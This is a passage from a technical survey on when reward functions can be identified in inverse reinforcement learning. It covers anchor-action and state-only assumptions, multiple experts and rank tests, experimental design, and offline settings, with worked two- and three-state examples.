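In 1993 Hotz and Miller used this rule in reverse, to calculate differences in action value from choice probabilities. With λ = 1, log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'). Rust's method restricts the reward to a formula with a few unknown parameters, solves the Bellman equation for each trial setting and keeps the setting that makes the observed choices most probable. Neither method can determine v from the choices alone. Rust's can return a single reward function only if the chosen formula rules out the alternatives.

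Economists also knew about the ambiguity early. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, nineteen years before Cao and colleagues' paper, that two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar also proposed what became the standard remedy in economics.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Their remedy is to assume that the observer already knows the reward of one action in every state, usually setting it to zero. Kang calls it the anchor action. If a₀ is the anchor action, setting r(s,a₀) = 0 in Theorem 1 gives

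v(s) = γ · Σ T(s'|s,a₀) · v(s') − λ log π(a₀|s).

This is one equation for each unknown value, and the system has exactly one solution. With "stay" as the anchor action, the example gives v(A) = 0.5 · v(A) + 1.61 and v(B) = 0.5 · v(B) + 0.22, so v(A) = 3.22 and v(B) = 0.45. The reward formula then gives "move" a reward of 2.77 in A and −2.77 in B. The expert spends about four fifths of its time in B, yet under this assumption A is the more valuable state, because an expert in A can earn the reward for leaving.

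Setting "move" to zero instead makes staying worth −0.92 in A and 0.92 in B, so B is now the more valuable state. Both solutions reproduce the policy exactly, but after the swap they predict "move" in A with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.61.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the original environment, because the assumption fits any softmax policy, but misleading for predictions about a new environment, which depend on the choice of anchor. The remedy is more convincing when the observer knows the anchor action's reward. In Rust's bus-engine application, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. A bus company could look up that cost, but there is no comparable evidence that staying in A is worth exactly zero.

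### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. R(s) is then the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the observer compares two actions:

λ · [log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s)] = γ · Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a')] · v(s').

In the example, the comparisons in A and B both give 1.39 = 0.5 · (v(B) − v(A)), so the values differ by 2.77. Since both states lead to the same two next states, the rewards differ by the same amount, and R(B) = R(A) + 2.77. For the optimal expert, the same assumption gave only R(B) ≥ R(A).

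Unlike an anchor action, this assumption can conflict with the policy. If the expert moved from A with probability 0.8 but stayed in B with probability 0.9, the two comparisons would require different values of v(B) − v(A), and no state-only reward would fit. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when all these equations have a common solution. Even a complete policy cannot confirm the assumption, however. The policy with 0.8 in both states fits a state-only reward, but it also fits r₀, under which the expert has no preference between A and B.

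Even when the assumption is true, the reward is identifiable only if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state carries a reward 10 higher than the others, but the expert cannot influence how often it reaches that state, so it chooses all actions equally often. It would do the same if all states had equal rewards.

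For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues give an exact test of whether a state-only reward is identifiable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. In the example, the agent can go from A to either A or B, so the reward is identifiable. The test fails for a commuter whose states alternate between mornings and evenings, however many choices there are at each time of day. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every morning reward and subtracting 2 from every evening reward doesn't change the commuter's choices, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss of the following evening.

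Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, relies on this kind of result. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of an imitating policy, and trains the policy to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier scores a step from s to s' as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The h terms are meant to account for any potential shaping, so that g is the true reward and remains valid in other environments.

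Kang examines what this achieves when training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic. The score then equals log π(a|s), which an observer with the complete policy already has. Splitting it into g and h gives the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, every state can follow some state (possibly itself), and the chains of links connect all the states. If g may also depend on the action, infinitely many splits fit equally well. Random transitions cause a further problem because the score depends on which state follows, while log π(a|s) does not.

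Cao and colleagues also find the original conditions imprecise about the role of actions. If an environment has only one action and every transition is possible, the chains connect all the states, but the expert has no choices, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. The two-state example meets all the conditions, so a perfectly trained classifier would make B worth 2.77 more than A. This would happen even if the expert's true reward were r₀, because the observed behaviour is the same in both cases.

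The next table compares the assumptions on the same complete policy, with rewards in the order A stay, A move, B stay, B move.

| Assumption | Recovered rewards | Probability of "move" in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay" has reward 0 | 0, 2.77, 0, −2.77 | 0.98 |
| "Move" has reward 0 | −0.92, 0, 0.92, 0 | 0.61 |
| Reward depends only on the state, with R(A) = 0 | 0, 0, 2.77, 2.77 | 0.20 |

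Each assumption identifies the reward, but they lead to different predictions. More demonstrations in the original environment couldn't provide evidence for one assumption over another, but observing the same expert, or another expert with the same reward, after the swap could.

### An unchanging reward and a known deadline

So far we have assumed that the expert acts indefinitely and always follows the same policy. An expert who knows how many decisions remain will usually change its policy as the end approaches. If nothing of value follows the last decision, that decision depends only on immediate rewards. The decision before it also depends on the value of the state it leads to. If the reward function stays the same, comparing the two decisions separates immediate reward from future value.

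Suppose that the expert starts in A and makes two decisions. Under r₀, it moves from A with probability 0.80 at the first decision and, if it is still in A, with probability 0.80 at the last. Under r₂, the probability is also 0.80 at the first decision but only 0.60 at the last, because the expert no longer has time to benefit from being in B. The two rewards now produce different behaviour, although no amount of data could distinguish them with an endless horizon.

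An observer who sees probabilities of 0.80 and then 0.60 can infer that the advantages of moving are 1.39 and 0.39. The difference of 1 is the discounted gain from making the last decision in B rather than in A, so the gain is 2 before discounting. Together with the last-step probabilities in both states, this gain determines r₂ up to a constant.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study this problem for deterministic transitions. When the expert always starts in the same state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. An observer who knows the complete policy can therefore work out the total for every trajectory, up to a constant. They call a reward weakly identifiable if the observer can recover these totals and strongly identifiable if the observer can also recover the reward of each state and action. To get the individual rewards from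 the totals, the observer must solve a system of linear equations, one per trajectory. This works only if the trajectories visit the states and actions in sufficiently different combinations.

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward at the deadline. Their Theorem 3 shows that the reward is identifiable only if the agent can reach every state from the starting state in the same number of steps. The commuter example fails this condition too, because after any given number of steps it is either always morning or always evening. Theorem 4 shows that if all states are reachable at the given horizon, the reward is identifiable when different sequences of actions divide the agent's discounted time among the states in enough independent ways. For deterministic transitions, they show that d + 1 decisions are enough if the agent can stay in its starting state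 and reach every other state within d steps. In the two-state example d is 1, which is why two decisions sufficed.

These results hold only if the reward stays the same over time. If it can change from one decision to the next, the ambiguity returns. The formula of Theorem 1 then applies at every step, and the value function for each step can be chosen freely except at the deadline, where the reward is known. The probabilities 0.80 and 0.60 would then also fit an expert who cares only about its current action and whose liking for "move" in A weakens between the first decision and the last.

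## Several experts with the same reward

Observing one entropy-regularised expert leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward function, and more demonstrations in the same environment cannot determine these numbers. Observing a second expert with the same reward function can, if that expert acts in a sufficiently different environment or has a different discount factor. The theory again assumes that the observer knows each expert's complete policy, transition probabilities, discount factor and λ.

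Data from several experts may come from one expert observed at different times. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest watching a single expert who adapts as the environment changes. A shared reward function is more plausible in that case than for two unrelated experts.

### A second set of equations

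For one expert, every choice of state values gives a reward function that fits the policy. If two experts have the same reward function, the reward computed from the first policy must equal the reward computed from the second. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two experts, this means that for every state and action

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ T₁(s'|s,a) · v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · Σ T₂(s'|s,a) · v₂(s').

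The observer knows everything here except the state values. With n states and k actions there are n × k equations and 2n unknowns, so two actions can be enough.

In the two-state example, suppose the first expert has λ = 1 and, as before, leaves A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. The second expert acts after the swap, when "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. This expert chooses "move" with probability 0.35 in A and 0.65 in B. Let d₁ be v₁(B) − v₁(A) and d₂ be the same difference for the second expert.

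The first policy implies that the immediate reward for "move" in A exceeds that for "stay" by 1.39 − 0.5d₁. For the second expert, "stay" is the action that leads to B, and the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "move" to that of "stay" in A is −0.61, calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The same reward difference is therefore −0.61 + 0.5d₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives d₁ + d₂ = 4.

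We get the other equation by comparing the states. "Stay" in A and "move" in B both lead to A before the swap and to B after it. Each expert also takes these two actions with equal probability, 0.2 for the first expert and 0.65 for the second. The next-state values and the probabilities therefore cancel when we subtract the reward for "stay" in A from the reward for "move" in B. The difference is d₁ for the first expert and d₂ for the second. The experts have the same reward, so d₁ = d₂. Together with the earlier equation, this gives d₁ = d₂ = 2, so the reward function is r₂ plus a constant.

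If the second expert had chosen "move" with probability 0.80 in A and 0.20 in B, the answer would have been r₀. One expert's policy was not enough to test the anchor-action and state-only assumptions. Under them, the probability of "move" in A after the swap would be 0.98, 0.61 or 0.20, and the observed probability of 0.35 rules out all three.

The four equations have a solution only if the second expert's probabilities of "move" in A and in B add up to 1. If both probabilities were 0.35, no reward function would fit both experts. The observer would then know that the experts have different rewards or that the behavioural model is wrong, but not which.

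The check is useful because r(s,a) has to be the same in both environments. Suppose the expert enjoys crossing from A to B. The expert is then rewarded for "move" before the swap and for "stay" after it, so r(s,a) changes even though the expert's tastes don't. In this example the equations then have no solution, which the observer would notice.

### The value-distinguishing condition and the rank test

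Cao and colleagues give a general condition under which two experts are enough. If two reward functions both fit both experts, their difference must be potential shaping in the first environment, based on some function w₁ of the state, and also potential shaping in the second, based on some function w₂. A pair of environments is value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ T₁(s'|s,a) · w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ · Σ T₂(s'|s,a) · w₂(s') for every state and action

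is possible only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Their Theorem 2 says that for such a pair, a reward function that fits both policies either doesn't exist or is unique up to an added constant.

This definition is hard to check directly because it refers to every possible pair of functions. Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. For each action a, let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The observer writes I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side and stacks the results for all actions. With |S| for the number of states, their Theorem 3 says that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

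rank = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a combination of the remaining ones. It cannot reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward leaves both policies unchanged. For the two-state example and its swapped version, both with γ = 0.5, the matrix is as follows.

| State and action | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
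| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, move | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two "stay" rows add up to 0.5 in every column, as do the two "move" rows, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. If the second expert had acted in the original environment with the same discount factor, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half and the rank would be only 2.

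The swap is one of many second environments that would work. In a particularly simple one, the agent stays where it is whichever action it takes. Its choice then has no effect on the future, so the action probabilities directly give the difference in immediate reward.

Even a small change to the environment is enough in theory. If each action in the second environment has the other action's effect one time in a hundred, the rank is still 3. But the expert would now choose "move" in A with probability 0.800 under r₀ and 0.797 under r₂, so an observer who had to count actions would need tens of thousands of visits to A to tell the two rewards apart. The rank test is also sensitive to errors in estimated transition probabilities.

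### A different discount factor

Alternatively, the second expert may act in the same environment but have a different discount factor. In the example, an expert with γ₂ = 0.9 and reward r₀ would still move from A with probability 0.80, because it has no preference between the states. With r₂, it would move with probability 0.90, because being in B next is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 1.

For this case, Rolland and colleagues reduce the test to checking the rank of a smaller matrix, formed by stacking the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1. In the example, the matrix contains only the difference between "stay" and "move". Its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required.

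They point out that the same condition determines whether a single expert's policy identifies a reward that depends only on the state. So a second discount factor lets the observer drop the state-only assumption in exactly the environments where that assumption would have been enough with one expert. The commuter's environment, where states alternate between mornings and evenings, again doesn't meet the condition.

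This method requires knowing both discount factors, which can't be determined from behaviour in one environment. Suppose that both experts in the example have γ = 0.5 but the observer believes that the second has γ = 0.9. The observer sees both follow the same policy, concludes that patience doesn't affect their choices, and infers r₀ whatever the true reward is.

### Tests on larger problems

Rolland and colleagues applied the rank test to 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. The required rank is 2 × 18 − 1 = 35, and all 100 problems had it. Cao and colleagues had already recovered rewards in problems of this size but had not checked that their condition held.

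Random environments are an easy case because two of them are unlikely to resemble each other. A grid-world is harder because each action can reach only nearby squares. The team used a grid of 100 squares in which the agent tries to move up, down, left or right but sometimes lands on a random neighbouring square instead. The true reward depended on the square and included a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. Two experts with discount factor γ = 0.9 faced random moves, one with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.2. The environments passed the rank test, and the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant. It also did so when the two experts faced the same randomness but had different discount factors.

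These experiments used exact policies, so they confirm the algebra and show that ordinary environments can meet the condition. They don't show how well the method would work with demonstrations.

### Variables the expert cannot influence

Many realistic environments fail the test no matter how many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Examples include the weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations.

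Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of 5 on every windy day. The agent cannot affect the wind, so the extra reward has the same expected total whatever it does, and its choices stay the same. The same holds in a windier environment or for an agent with a different discount factor. The observer can therefore add a separate constant to the reward for each value of a variable the experts cannot control, without contradicting any expert's behavior. For the commuter, that variable is the time of day.

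The team's example from finance is the Strebulaev–Whited model, in which a firm repeatedly decides how much to invest. The state combines the firm's capital with its productivity, which varies at random. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, and the firm can choose from 20 rates of investment. The two environments differed only in the volatility of productivity, 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 required.

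Separate constants for the 20 levels of productivity, the uncontrollable variable, account for only 19 of the missing 247. The rest presumably arises because the two environments were so similar.

Restricting the possible rewards removed the remaining ambiguity. In this model the true reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. An observer who knows this only has to find the three weights. The team derived a rank test for such cases by adding one column to the matrix for each weight. The matrix had rank 803, the largest possible with 2 × 400 state values and 3 weights, so the reward could be identified exactly, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Even the uncertainty about an added constant disappeared, because no weighting of the three quantities gives the firm the same nonzero reward in every situation.

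This success depends on having the right list of quantities. A firm's accounts list them, but nobody has a comparable list for a commuter or a mouse. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses weaker prior knowledge, assuming that the reward is sparse or has low rank. It considers an expert who has a deadline and whose reward may change at every step, the case where knowing one policy narrows down the reward least.

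### Prediction without identification

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment does not need to identify the reward if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same policy there. For example, the extra reward for windy days makes no difference unless the agent can influence how much wind it experiences, such as by moving somewhere calmer.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this in their Theorem 11. The observer has watched experts in environments 1 and 2 and wants to predict the policy in environment 3. The theorem compares the matrix for the first two environments with the larger matrix that would apply if the observer had also watched a third expert. Every reward function that fits the first two experts gives the correct policy in environment 3 if and only if

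rank for three environments = rank for two environments + |S|.

A third expert would add |S| unknown state values. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the additional equations only determine those values, and the third expert would reveal nothing new about the reward. If it rises by more, the third expert would rule out some of the remaining reward functions, at least one of which would have given a wrong prediction. The same reasoning explains why a single expert in the two-state example did not help predict behaviour after the swap.

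The investment model met this condition. After observing the firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the team correctly predicted its policy at 0.6, fifteen times the larger observed value, even though the reward was far from identifiable.

They also tested a windy grid, in which the wind pushes the agent one extra square in a random direction. The state included the wind direction, so the 100 squares gave 400 states. Each expert acted under a different distribution of wind directions. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and adding more made no difference. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the four had faced. The team conjectures that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

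If experts in the same environment differ only in their discount factors, two can be enough to predict a third with any discount factor. They are enough if the environment has an action whose transition matrix commutes with all the others, so that taking it before or after any other action leads to the same distribution of states. An action that always leaves the agent where it is has this property. Without such an action the prediction can fail, and the team gives an example with three states and two actions. But the condition isn't necessary, since two experts were still enough in the windy grid, where moves don't quite commute because the edges block some of them.

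### An experimenter who designs the environments

The rank test also works if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy in the expert's objective, but it does not apply to an expert who always takes the best action. For such an expert, two environments rarely determine the reward. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can still recover the reward by choosing the environments, as a psychologist studying a mouse can by changing the maze.

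In the first setting, the experimenter can choose every transition probability and sees the expert's complete policy in each environment. The reward depends only on the state. The algorithm for this setting consists of two searches.

The first search finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and gives each pair the structure of the two-state example, so that the expert's choice ranks the two. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Finding the best of d states takes about log₂ d experiments, and finding the worst takes about as many again.

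The second search compares every other state with the best and worst states. In each of these other states, the expert can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If the expert takes the gamble, the reward of its current state is at most the gamble's average reward, and if it stays, the reward is at least that average.

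Suppose that A is the worst state with reward 0, B is the best with reward 1, and a third state C has a reward of 0.3. In the first experiment, the expert can stay in C or take a gamble that leads to B with probability 1/2 and to A otherwise. It gambles, so R(C) is at most 0.5. In the next experiment, the probability of B is 1/4 and the expert stays, so R(C) is at least 0.25. In the third, the probability is 3/8 and the expert gambles, so R(C) is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each experiment halves the interval, and the experimenter can test all the states in the same experiment with a different gamble for each.

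To learn the reward of each of d states to within ε, the algorithm needs O(log(d/ε)) experiments. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it needs about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest. The algorithm uses the known probabilities of the gambles to measure how much better one state is than another, rather than choice frequencies, because this expert never chooses at random.

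The result is a reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change how an optimal expert behaves. Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own theorem, which leaves only an added constant undetermined. They can determine the scale because they know λ, which measures how much the expert values randomness in units of reward.

### Choosing the next maze

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an experimenter could control the environment completely, so they also study the case where the experimenter must choose from a limited set of environments. Each experiment adds linear inequalities and shrinks the set of feasible reward functions. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in this set's volume, whichever of the remaining reward functions is the true one. They prove that this algorithm needs only a logarithmic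 factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to achieve nearly the same reduction.

They tested the algorithm on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One random square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. The agent had a discount factor of 0.8, and the experimenter could choose where to put the walls. After each experiment, they used a version of Ng and Russell's rule to select one reward function from those that fitted all the policies so far. They measured the largest error in any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

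| Method, with complete policies | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result is the best from 100 random mazes and ten settings of the rule, so a typical maze would have done worse. The rule favors small rewards, which suits a grid where 94 of the 100 squares have no reward. But all the methods used the same rule, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because the mazes they usually produced provided no more information about the reward.

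Amin and Singh repeated the comparison with trajectories, which leave the policy unknown in the squares the agent doesn't visit. The greedy algorithm filled in the missing actions arbitrarily instead of allowing for every possible completion, even though a wrong guess adds inequalities that the true reward may violate. They report that the greedy algorithm converged faster than the random ones, but they give error figures only for complete policies.

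### Changing the task instead of the environment

An experimenter who cannot rebuild the environment may still be able to offer the expert additional rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who carries out many tasks. The person's total reward is the sum of a fixed, unknown part, such as a concern for courteous driving, and a known part that depends on the task, such as a reward for parking the car. A learning agent tries to infer the fixed part so that it can act on the person's behalf.

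If the agent can choose the tasks, a single environment is enough. In every state, one action keeps the person there and the other leads permanently to a reference state whose total reward is zero. The agent varies the known reward for staying to find the point at which the person would rather leave. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight tasks narrow each of them to an interval less than 0.01 wide. The number of tasks needed for an interval of width ε grows as O(log(1/ε)) and doesn't depend on the number of states, since each complete policy shows the person's choice in every state. The known rewards also fix the scale, so only an added constant remains undetermined, even though the person is optimal.

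The agent usually can't choose its tasks. In the second version of the problem, it proposes a policy for each new task, and the person reveals the optimal policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of possible reward functions and uses the one at its centre to choose a policy. Each such mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent then fits a new, smaller one around the other half. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, whatever the tasks and their order. For ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, the bound in the proof is about 1,065 mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

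This result does not guarantee that the agent will identify the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the policy it saw the first time and make no more mistakes without learning anything else. As in Theorem 11, the agent needs only the information relevant to its tasks to behave well.

Amin and colleagues also replace complete policies with trajectories. When the agent takes a bad action, the person demonstrates what to do from that state onwards, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state. The agent averages a batch of these corrections before it updates the ellipsoid. The bound on mistakes grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the bound.

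Recent work returns to the choice of environments to limit the number of demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then choose the environments that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Their guarantee covers predictions under any transition probabilities, and its rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem, in which a teacher selects what to show a learner. Their teacher combines demonstrations with other kinds of feedback from several environments. With the same amount of feedback, its learners lost much less reward in new environments than learners whose teacher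 spread the feedback uniformly.

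## States the expert never visits

The results on several experts assumed that the observer knows each expert's complete policy. Even unlimited demonstrations may not reveal it, because they show how an expert acts only in the states it reaches. Whether an expert leaves some states unvisited depends on the environment, the starting state and the behavioural model.

### When recordings cover every state

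One endless recording of an entropy-regularised expert is enough if the agent can get from any state to any other. Cao and colleagues state this accessibility condition precisely. For every pair of states s and s', there must be a finite sequence of states s = s₁, s₂, …, sₙ = s' and actions a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ with

T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · T(s₃|s₂,a₂) · … · T(sₙ|sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) > 0.

The condition describes only the environment, and an expert need not use the routes that exist. An entropy-regularised expert does use them, because it takes every action with positive probability. From any state, its probability of reaching s' within a fixed number of steps is at least some positive constant. It gets infinitely many attempts, so with probability 1 it visits s' and takes every action there infinitely often.

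The condition fails, for example, in an environment with three states, A, B and C. From B, the agent can stay or go to A. From A, it can stay, go to B or go to C. It can never leave C. The discount factor is 0.5, and the rewards are R(A) = −3, R(B) = 0 and R(C) = 1. An entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 stays in B with probability 0.74, and from A it goes to C with probability 0.60. If it starts in B, it makes on average about six decisions in B and fewer than two in A before it enters C. Recording it for longer after that adds no information about how it acts in A or B.

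Many separate recordings that start in B solve this problem, since each one adds a few decisions in A and B. "Unlimited demonstrations" can mean one endless recording or infinitely many recordings, and here only the second gives the observer the complete policy. With repeated starts, the expert only has to be able to reach every state from the starting state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any two entropy-regularised experts in the same environment, with the same starting distribution and a fixed number of decisions, give zero probability to the same sets of trajectories, whatever their rewards. If a state is missing from unlimited recordings of such an expert, no agent could have reached it from that start in the time available, so its absence gives no information about the expert's preferences. An optimal expert without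 entropy regularisation, by contrast, may never visit a state because it is avoiding it.

A deadline adds another difficulty because the expert's policy can change from one decision to the next. The observer has to learn a separate policy for each time step, and each recording contains only one decision per step. Cao and colleagues point out that this requires many recordings rather than a single long one. But if the expert in the two-state example always starts in A and makes two decisions, no number of recordings will show what it would do in B at the first decision.

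Cao and colleagues also describe a starting state that the agent leaves immediately and can never re-enter. The observer sees the expert act there, but the agent collects that state's reward exactly once whatever it does, so adding a constant to that reward doesn't change its behaviour.

### An optimal expert who stays in B

Suppose the expert in the three-state environment is perfectly optimal and starts in B. C gives a reward of 1 at every step, so v(C) = 2. The best action in A is to go to C, which gives v(A) = −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2. In B, staying forever has value 0 and going to A has value 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The expert therefore stays in B, and every recording consists of "stay" repeated forever.

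The observer knows the environment but not what the expert would do in A. The Ng–Russell inequalities give a different feasible reward set for each of the three possibilities.

| Expert's action in A | Reward functions that fit | Includes (−3, 0, 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Go to C | R(C) ≥ R(B) ≥ ½(R(A) + R(C)) | Yes |
| Go to B | R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C) | No |
| Stay | R(A) = R(B) ≥ R(C) | No |
| Unknown | R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ ½(R(A) + R(C)) | Yes |

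An observer who guessed that the expert would go from A to B would conclude that R(B) ≥ R(C). This would exclude the true rewards, even though they fit everything the expert did. Amin and Singh's rule for trajectories avoids this mistake by keeping every reward function that fits at least one completion of the partial policy. Here the partial policy specifies only "stay" in B, so the feasible set is the union of the first three rows, which simplifies to the last row.

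The two inequalities in the last row mean that the expert cannot gain by moving to A, or by passing through A to reach C. The expert's behaviour in B therefore limits the rewards of states it never visits. If R(A) = −3 and R(B) = 0, then R(C) can be at most 3, because a larger reward would make it worth passing through A. Any lower value of R(C) is also consistent with the expert's behaviour in B. With R(C) = 1, an expert placed in A would go to C, and with R(C) = −1 it would go to B. Even unlimited recordings from B cannot distinguish these two cases, though a single recording that starts in A would.

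Listing every completion of the expert's policy quickly becomes impractical, since 20 unvisited states with four actions each allow about a trillion. When the recordings cover every state the expert can reach, the observer can instead test a candidate reward function by solving the forward problem once and checking whether any policy would earn more than the expert from the same start.

### What unlimited recordings determine

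Besides the complete policy, two other objects can describe an expert's behaviour. The policy on visited states gives action probabilities only where the expert goes. The distribution of trajectories gives the probability of each possible recording.

An observer with unlimited independent recordings of the expert from the same starting distribution can learn the distribution of trajectories. This distribution determines the expert's policy on the states it visits. An observer who knows that policy, the starting distribution and the transition probabilities can likewise work out the distribution of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this equivalence for entropy-regularised experts, even with infinitely many states and actions, if the observer ignores differences that occur with probability zero. Their statistical guarantees do not assume that the expert covers every state.

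When the expert never visits some states, the complete policy contains more information than the trajectory distribution. Suppose two experts both stay in B, but from A one would go to B and the other to C. They have the same trajectory distribution even though their complete policies differ.

The recordings must also be long enough. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a short argument for how long. If the expert can reach a state by a route that passes through some other state twice, it can also reach it by the same route without the loop, so it can reach every state on its path in fewer steps than there are states. If the expert is perfectly optimal, the paper's method needs the data to show only which states the expert visits and which actions it takes there, because the reward function the method selects depends on nothing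 else in the demonstrations.

### Unknown transitions in offline data

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, propose a definition of the feasible reward set for this setting. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Theirs requires only that the expert earn the highest possible expected total from its starting distribution:

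J(π_E, r) = max over all policies π of J(π, r),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under r. They prove that this is the same as requiring the expert's action to be best in every state it visits, regardless of what it would do elsewhere. They work with a fixed number of steps, but in the three-state example their definition gives the same set as Amin and Singh's, apart from the bounds on rewards.

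Their reason for the weaker requirement is that a new agent trained on one of these reward functions will follow the expert's path and so, ties aside, will never enter the states where the reward might mislead it. This argument is convincing if the new agent starts where the expert did, but it fails if someone places the agent in A or if the agent can end up there by accident.

Even this feasible set depends on the transition probabilities, which we have so far assumed the observer knows. An observer who has only seen "stay" in B doesn't know where the other action leads, and so can't tell what the expert gave up by staying. Lazzati and colleagues therefore add recordings of a second agent, which takes the expert's actions in the states the expert visits but may also try others. Unlimited data reveal the transition probabilities for every state-action pair that this agent covers, but any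 probabilities remain possible for the rest.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with two sets that the observer can learn. The sub-feasible set contains the reward functions that make the expert optimal under every transition model that agrees with the data. The super-feasible set contains those that make the expert optimal under at least one such model. The true feasible set contains the first set and is contained in the second, and they prove that these are the tightest bounds an observer can learn.

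The next table applies their definitions to the three-state example, with unlimited data and rewards that depend only on the state.

| Actions in the data | Sub-feasible set | Super-feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| B stay | R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C) | All reward functions |
| B stay, B to A, A to B | R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ ½(R(A) + R(C)) | R(B) ≥ R(A) |
| All actions | R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ ½(R(A) + R(C)) | The same |

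Recordings of the expert alone don't show where the untried action in B leads. It might lead straight to C, so a reward function is certain to fit only if no state is better than B. It might also leave the agent in B, in which case every reward function fits. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the true rewards (−3, 0, 1) fit. Once a second agent has gone from B to A and back, the observer knows that the only way out of B leads through A. This establishes that the true rewards fit, even though neither agent has visited C.

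Lazzati and colleagues call one consequence of poor coverage a "bitter lesson". If all the recordings come from an expert with a deterministic policy, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, because an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's, and then only the immediate rewards differ. A reward function that gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other is always in the set, but it only restates what the expert did. The observer can be certain only of rewards that would lead a completely short-sighted expert to act the same way.

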